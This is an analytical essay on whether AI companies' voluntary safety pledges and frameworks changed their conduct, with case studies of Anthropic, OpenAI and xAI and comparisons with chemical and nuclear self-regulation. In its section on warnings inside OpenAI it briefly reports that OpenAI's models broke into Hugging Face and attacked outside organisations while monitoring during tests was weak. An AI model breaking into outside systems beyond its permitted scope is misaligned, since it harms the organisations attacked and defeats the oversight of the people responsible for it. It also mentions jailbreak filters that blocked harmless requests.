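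Wang and colleagues found that the average company met about half of the indicators (52% in the published abstract, 53% in a preprint). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies, including Palantir, scored zero for protecting model weights. But Palantir has full marks in the detailed tables because it doesn't develop frontier models. Using that score raises the average for this commitment from 17% to 23%.

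For example, a company passed the indicator for internal red-teaming if its public documents showed that its own staff tested its models in areas including misuse, risks to society and national security. Amazon passed because it described such tests. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises but failed because it hadn't published evidence that they covered those areas, though they may have covered all of them. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its other promises in private and still score badly. Wang and colleagues defend relying on public evidence because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. This rule is hardest to defend for the security of model weights, because publishing details could help thieves.

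Some of Wang and colleagues' scores are probably too generous. Companies without audio or image models automatically passed all four indicators on marking AI-generated content. Google, Microsoft and Meta got credit for including AI in their programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. A year after the first pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that these programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, said such a programme arguably still met the pledge's vague wording. Wang and colleagues also gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, although a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company rushed its tests of GPT-4o and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was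 safe.

The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions. They would have agreed on roughly 50% if each had answered yes at random about half the time, so the wording left a lot of room for judgement.

### Which companies scored well

The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

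The two comparisons largely measure the same thing, because all six Forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September.

Forum members may have scored higher because the Forum helped them develop shared expectations about safety, but there are simpler explanations. Wang and colleagues gave members credit for sharing information through the Forum, which could account for two of the 30 indicators, or about 7 points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members. The members also include the biggest developers, which publish long technical reports on their models, so scorers can find more evidence to credit.

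Companies were more likely to document the promises that also helped them sell products, which fits the view that incentives matter most. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power. Some of this difference may come from the audit's method, because a feature is easier to demonstrate in public than a team's authority to stop a launch.

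### The missing baseline

The audit can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' practices before July 2023 or score developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. They suspect that the first signatories did better because the commitments already suited the way those companies worked.

The signatories' average score of 53% at the end of 2024 doesn't by itself show whether the pledges changed what companies did. That would require a comparison with earlier scores and with similar companies that didn't sign. Suppose the signatories had averaged 40% before the pledges. If the non-signatories' average had risen from 30% to 43% over the same period, the pledges would appear to have added nothing. If it had stayed at 30%, the pledges might explain the signatories' 13-point rise, although companies that already planned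 to improve may have been more willing to sign. A researcher could attempt this comparison with archived documents.

### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and the number of signatories later reached 20.

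The Seoul commitments went further than those made at the White House. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the central promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. The signatories had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. By November 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so. The other eight included Mistral and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed.

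This looks like the race to the top that Amodei describes, since one company adopted a practice and its main rivals copied it within eight months. But governments also pushed for frameworks by convening the Seoul summit, and California and the European Union later wrote frameworks into their rules. Most of the 12 companies published only after Seoul, so imitation alone can't explain the spread. The spread also seems to have stalled, since Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026.

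### What the frameworks promise

A company can easily publish a framework that requires little of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

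These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard from much older industries. They also scored only the text of each framework, so a company with good practices and a brief document would score badly. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

Comparing the companies with each other avoids the problem of the demanding standard. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median is 20%. Anthropic, for example, describes in some detail an executive role responsible for risk, but the median company scores zero on this criterion. Appointing a risk officer costs far less than delaying a model, so if companies competed hard to look safe, we would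 expect them to have copied cheap measures like this one. By the end of 2025, many more companies had adopted a framework than had adopted the best ideas from other companies' frameworks.

Vague wording is a related problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken such a promise, and neither can rivals deciding whether to rely on it.

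Legal enforcement could make the wording even vaguer. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less, unless the law sets a minimum for what a framework must contain.

### Missing reports and weaker promises

xAI is the clearest case of a company retreating from its commitments. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber abilities, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite a commitment to share such results.

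Better-resourced developers fell short in smaller ways. In the spring of 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies could have published these reports on time without losing a lead, so competitive pressure is a weaker excuse here than it would be for refusing to pause development.

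In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, and said it would publicly acknowledge any such change. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless release could weaken safeguards at every company. In principle such clauses could also deter careless releases, because a company has less to gain from going first if it knows its rivals will respond. But relaxing safeguards in response would also add to the danger.

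### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it published a new version without this commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter in comments to TIME quoted by Futurism, saying he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

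Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
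| It has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second commitment is to hold back if the others do, as a careful player would in a stag hunt. But it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, and Anthropic judges the evidence itself. Anthropic would be released from the promise if even one rival were secretive.

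Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explains it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as severely. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

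Karnofsky also doubts that one company's pause would persuade others to act. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince the public that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such inconclusive evidence might appear to be raising a false alarm.

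He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. These companies fit the type of rival in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. If he is right, no story about mutual restraint would persuade them to pause, and Anthropic's promise would only have helped them catch up. He does not name the companies or give evidence of their plans.

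### What the old promise achieved

Karnofsky still thinks the old policy changed what Anthropic did. He believes the company's models resist jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without it. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and the filters sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. He attributes most of the policy's effect to common knowledge inside the company that leaders had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone who endangered it could expect objections. He thinks the threat of a pause had little effect.

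This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a public commitment changed a developer's conduct in a way that somewhat hurt its business. The process also resembles how a shared narrative works, although it took place among colleagues who answered to the same managers, not among rivals. However, Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, because he had just removed the threat of a pause and his account implies that the company would lose little without it.

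The new policy relies more heavily on this mechanism. It replaces the threat of a pause with a public list of goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The company does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its rewards programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, three months early. A public goal can therefore lead a company to do the work without a severe penalty for failure, at least when the company chooses a goal it expects to reach.

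### Whether the promise was always conditional

Anthropic's promise had an escape clause from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how it changed. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing on an imminent global catastrophe. Under the much broader 2024 version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Within about a year, the condition had gone from an extreme event to something a competitor might do in the ordinary course of business.

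The company also loosened other parts of the policy. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between some evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequency over quality. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders, saying that the threats did not warrant it. It brought the standard into force the same month. These reasons may be sound, but all three changes made the policy easier to follow.

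Many readers still took the pause as a firm commitment, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. But a norm depends on what people expect, and few people base their expectations on a footnote. Recruits and rivals who believed Anthropic would stop could act on that belief whether or not it was accurate. Some of them have since lost trust in the company's other promises.

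Neither explanation fully fits the details of the revision. If Anthropic had only been following a conditional norm, it should have kept its promise until a rival broke the norm. But it changed its policy even though it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It made the change because of what it expected rivals to do, and the race narrative encourages that expectation. This is some evidence that beliefs about rivals affect a developer's decisions.

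The timing favours the incentive explanation. The promise to pause survived for more than two years while Anthropic's models were well short of the thresholds at which keeping it would have hurt the company. Anthropic accepted the cost of filters and security work, then withdrew the one promise that could have made it lose its position in the industry. Karnofsky denies that a sudden realisation about the prospects for regulation prompted the change, and says he had argued for it for about a year. But over that period, Anthropic came closer to the point where the promise might take effect.

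Both explanations can hold at once, as they do in a stag hunt. Anthropic's stated reason includes both the disadvantage of pausing alone and doubts about its rivals. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to give the company good evidence that its rivals would hold back, then see whether it did too. Its new policy implies that it would, but nobody has tested this.

Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to maintain a promise it won't fulfil. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also think a pause would have sent a credible warning, which a published report admitting high risk would not. They worry more that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will cite the revision to justify weakening their own without adding anything in return.

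They also point out that the starting point changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not keep up. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards for future models and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both rules are conditional, but they could lead to very different results, as different opening moves did for the copying players in the AI race model. If frontier developers behave at all like those players, the default each one announces matters a good deal, even though it can abandon that default later.

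Although Anthropic's policy no longer contained a general promise to delay training, the company said on 30 November 2026, nine months after the revision, that it was delaying the training of its latest model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

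## Cases in which leaders' intentions met company incentives

If private intentions have little effect, an AI company should behave much the same whether or not its leaders fear a catastrophe. Founders, directors and employees have sometimes acted on that fear in ways that hurt themselves or their company, and the results give a rough idea of how much good intentions affect what a company does.

These cases are a biased sample. Journalists report resignations and boardroom fights, but they rarely report when an engineer asks for another week of testing and gets it. Most of the evidence about people's motives comes from their own statements, often made during a lawsuit or before a share sale.

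### Founders who wanted a safer competitor

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows OpenAI's founders trying to limit the influence of commercial motives. They planned a nonprofit in which researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, and the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

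OpenAI's founders were competing with Google before they had announced anything. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, which Google owned, was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk had already urged the group to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding "hopeless" next to Google or Facebook. Two months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, his co-founders said he worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

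OpenAI (2024) dates its turn towards profit to early 2017, when its leaders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power. By 13 July Musk, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company the following year.

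Musk was writing to colleagues rather than trying to impress an official, so the email is some evidence that the founders believed the China story as well as using it. But the story gave them another reason for a change they were already considering because of the cost of computing. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured again (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The emails became public through a legal fight between Musk and OpenAI, and each side had reason to release the ones that helped its case.

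Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and set up the company in 2021, presenting it as the more safety-minded developer (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote in a post that staff believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so Anthropic has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Altman had made nearly the same argument about Google in 2015. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Distrust of existing developers therefore helped to produce OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

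In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors in itself raises the risk of disaster. Under assumptions that give a 50% chance of disaster with two hostile teams, the chance with four is 75%. However, the model assumes that all teams are alike, so it excludes the founders' main argument, that their company would be more careful than the others.

The founders' intentions clearly mattered, since some of today's leading developers might not exist without them. The shared narrative that AI will "happen anyway" also helped turn a wish for safety into a reason to build. Someone who fears AI might campaign against it if they think others could still refrain from building it, but they have a reason to start a company if they think it will be built regardless. Once the company exists, it has to pay for staff and computing power, and incentives explain OpenAI's later changes of structure better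 than its founders' original aims do.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's founders had given its nonprofit board legal control so that it could put the mission ahead of profit. In November 2023 the board used this power against the chief executive:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The board removes Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. Brockman loses his post as chairman and resigns as president |
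| 19 November | Talks about Altman's return fail, and the board chooses Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive |
| 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threaten to follow them unless the board resigns |
| 21 November | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board, which keeps only one of the directors who removed him |

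Fortune (2025) attributes Altman's firing to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. Sutskever, also a director, had compiled secret memos alleging that Altman had misled executives and directors, including about safety procedures. Tech Brew describes the memos as a basis for a later New Yorker investigation. The employees wrote in their letter that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If that is accurate, at least some directors were willing to accept an enormous commercial loss.

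Almost everyone else had a lot to lose. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no board seat. The crisis also put in doubt a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, in which employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year.

The letter also solved a coordination problem. An employee who left alone would have lost colleagues and unvested shares and done little to move the board. If nearly everyone left together, the board would control an almost empty company. Because employees signed publicly, they could see how many others were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer of jobs reduced the risk of leaving first. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the board's action. Employees' expectations about each other therefore mattered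 as well as money, although in this case they helped to restore the company's course.

The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 is strong evidence that a few people's convictions, even with legal authority behind them, cannot easily override the combined interests of staff and investors. It is weaker evidence that profit beat safety. The board never gave employees a detailed explanation, and many may have signed the letter demanding Altman's return because they trusted him or thought the directors incompetent. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board fired him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had commissioned the review, but the old directors had also spoken mainly about candour. Nobody knows whether staff would have supported a board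 that asked them to delay a dangerous model and explained why.

### A resignation and a reply

Coxon had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He told Curi and Caputo that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. This was a real sacrifice, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. His post reached more than 100 million people overnight.

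In it he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, the two companies are behaving in much the same way even though their staff think quite differently about the danger.

However, Coxon told Curi and Caputo that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what the pressure would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help staff justify pushing ahead. This is rare testimony that the race narrative influences people inside a frontier developer, though it comes from one employee who stayed only a short time.

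Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what staff believe. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for making superintelligence safe, and was not clearly on track to have one. Nolan also quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

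If concern rises with seniority, the people with the most power to slow down are also the most worried, and they still haven't stopped. Marks's two causes have different implications. A senior employee who keeps building because of commercial pressure is acting against her own wishes. If she instead keeps building because she thinks a careless rival would otherwise win, she is acting on her wishes, and better evidence about the rival could change her mind. Hubinger and Coxon shared the fear but made opposite choices, so knowing how worried someone is isn't enough to predict what they will do.

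Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, believes Coxon was sincere but had arranged press coverage before posting. He also thinks life inside the leading companies distorts people's judgement, and describes staff there as working with "religious energy". If he is right, the agreement between Coxon, Hubinger and Marks is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because they all came from the same environment. It would still be evidence that a shared account of the future can spread among colleagues. Lambert attributes the post's reach partly to timing. Earlier resignations over safety had drawn little notice outside the field, but by September OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and AI had produced major mathematical results.

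### Warnings inside OpenAI

Months before that break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries this account from the New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages.

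AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Staff complained, for example, that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many unrelated projects. After meetings with leaders and directors, some were convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about their concerns. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

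The company did much more after the break-in than it had during years of private concern. In August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, OpenAI also slowed some of its AI development and paused the release of GPT-6.1. This fits the view that companies respond to incentives, because the public failure brought scrutiny from customers and officials that an internal email could not. But the executives may also have learned from the break-in, because until July they could have honestly believed that one was unlikely.

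A chief executive's worries about extinction will also have little effect on a testing schedule that other people set to meet a release date. In this case, employees told the Times that Brockman and the head of security, Dane Stuckey, made most of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

OpenAI disputes the claims of neglect, saying it takes every report seriously, invests heavily in security, and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories. Most of the critics are anonymous or have left the company, and readers hear more often about warnings that came true than about those that did not. Speaking up may also have become riskier. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information.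 Even if the allegation is true, colleagues deciding whether to report a problem could take the dismissals as a warning.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the best evidence that leaders' convictions can change what a company does. The department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand.

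The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could prevent military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. The contract was a small loss, since even the full $200 million, paid in a single year, would have been about 1.4% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue Anthropic had reported that month. The label was a much bigger threat, and Anthropic told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court declined to suspend a parallel designation.

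Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits and had protected them in the contract. Some readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it had refused from Anthropic, and one suspected that later clauses might cancel the protections. Altman soon conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stricter wording on surveillance.

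Staff at rival companies were more supportive. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the same uses, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement. Their pressure may help explain why OpenAI changed its contract. If so, it would be a modest example of a race to the top, in which one company's refusal made a weaker position embarrassing for another. The military could still get advanced AI, however, because a competitor was ready to supply it.

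The refusal may also have helped Anthropic's business. Two days later, Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Later in the year, according to ThePrint, Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion, compared with roughly $40 billion for OpenAI. Demand for AI was growing so quickly that nobody can say how much the dispute contributed, if at all. The figures show that defying the government did not ruin the company, but Amodei could not have been sure of that in February, when officials were also threatening to use emergency powers to force it to comply. A leader who cared only about reputation could have looked for a vaguer compromise, as OpenAI arguably did.

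On 24 February, two days before Amodei's refusal, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause training. In the same week, the company was willing to risk a customer and the government's goodwill for a principle, but not its place at the frontier. Incentives appear to have limited what its leaders would sacrifice, and within that limit their convictions made a difference. Another difference between the decisions was that Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons whatever other companies did, whereas it believed that pausing alone would only let less careful developers set the pace.

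### Altman delays a public offering

In late September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

The delay was already under discussion months earlier, for other reasons. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, was pushing for 2027 while Altman wanted to list in the last quarter of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that in June advisers told Altman he could wait until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion or list sooner at a lower one, and that he refused to accept less. Around that time, Altman also gave staff a broader reason. The Decoder quotes him as saying that self-improving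 AI might change the world in surprising ways, and that there might be "good reasons to be a private company during that time".

Because the financial argument came first, the safety argument may be a justification for a decision OpenAI was already inclined to make. By September, however, private investors were discussing a price 40% above Altman's target, so the valuation problem he had faced in June may have disappeared. He could have used that price to support a quick listing. But the private money also made it much easier to wait, and a company that lists shares has to describe its risks to investors, which would have been awkward just after OpenAI's models had attacked outside organisations.

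Waiting still had disadvantages for OpenAI. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* notes that if Anthropic listed first, it could pull further ahead in value and offer recruits shares they could easily sell. But OpenAI might also learn from any trouble Anthropic ran into. The delay is weak evidence of conviction, because OpenAI had good commercial reasons to wait and gave up far less than it would have by stopping the training of its next model. According to Nolan, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

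Altman's argument suggests that intentions could also matter before a costly safety decision arises. A leader who expects one can try to arrange the company's incentives in advance, for instance by avoiding shareholders who would punish a delay. OpenAI's founders tried something similar when they gave control to a nonprofit board. That arrangement failed in 2023, partly because the company had come to depend on Microsoft and on staff with valuable shares. Staying private while raising another $30 billion could leave OpenAI just as dependent on its investors.

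### Sacrifices that few people see

A reputation for caution can attract recruits and customers, so a well-publicised sacrifice can always be explained as self-interest. Restraint that outsiders barely notice is better evidence of conviction. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly, it says, to avoid speeding up an AI race. Few people outside the field had heard of the company, so it could expect little praise for waiting, and it gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. Its leaders also wanted more time for safety tests, and they could not have known how large the chatbot market would be. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

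## What shared pledges did in chemicals, nuclear power and banking

The audits of AI companies' pledges had no comparison group. Chemical makers and banks offer better evidence because many did not join their industry's pledge, so researchers could compare what members and non-members did over several years. Nearly all nuclear operators and molecular biologists took part in theirs, so there is no comparison group for them either, but they accepted stricter limits than AI companies have so far.

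### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged the reputation of other chemical companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. King and Lenox use the term "reputational commons" for a reputation that all companies in an industry rely on and any one of them can damage.

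The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled one for falling short.

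King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 American plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level they expected for a plant of its size and industry.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis, which relied on companies that joined or left after 1990, the difference could have been due to chance, but few companies had joined or left. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, however, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it.

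Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and dealt with a weakness of the earlier study, that companies chose whether to join the programme. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to get help, and its later record would then make the programme look worse than it is. The researchers therefore looked for circumstances that make a company more likely to join but should not directly affect the plant they are studying. Their draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. If Dow joins because of that pressure, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana.

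They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain. In the draft, which used fewer plants, most estimates showed no effect and several showed a rise of 7–9% in air pollution per employee. Neither version found that the programme made the average member cleaner.

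### Why companies with poor records joined

King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to join if they were large, well known or dirtier than others in the same business. Large and famous companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. A dirty company could use membership as cover, because outsiders could not easily tell members apart, and after an accident it could say it had followed accepted practice. This protection also gave it less reason to spend money on cutting emissions.

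Economists call the first problem adverse selection, where a scheme attracts the least desirable members, and the second moral hazard, where protection makes people less careful. But companies with poor records may have joined because they had the most to learn from others, and members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly. Either way, if a pledge is easy to sign and nobody checks it, outsiders cannot tell from a signature which companies are careful. A safety framework that any AI developer can write for itself has the same weakness.

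Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. The estimates differ widely, but both suggest that the programme helped, even without outside inspectors.

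The difference may come from who bears the harm. An explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little notice. Companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents, and they could use the codes to learn how. If AI developers are similar, their pledges will probably do more to prevent failures that embarrass the company responsible than to reduce risks that fall on everyone.

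These studies describe the programme's early form. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the accident, each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of the industry's response. Afterward, the utilities concluded that a bad operator anywhere could ruin them all, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Rees considers INPO highly successful.

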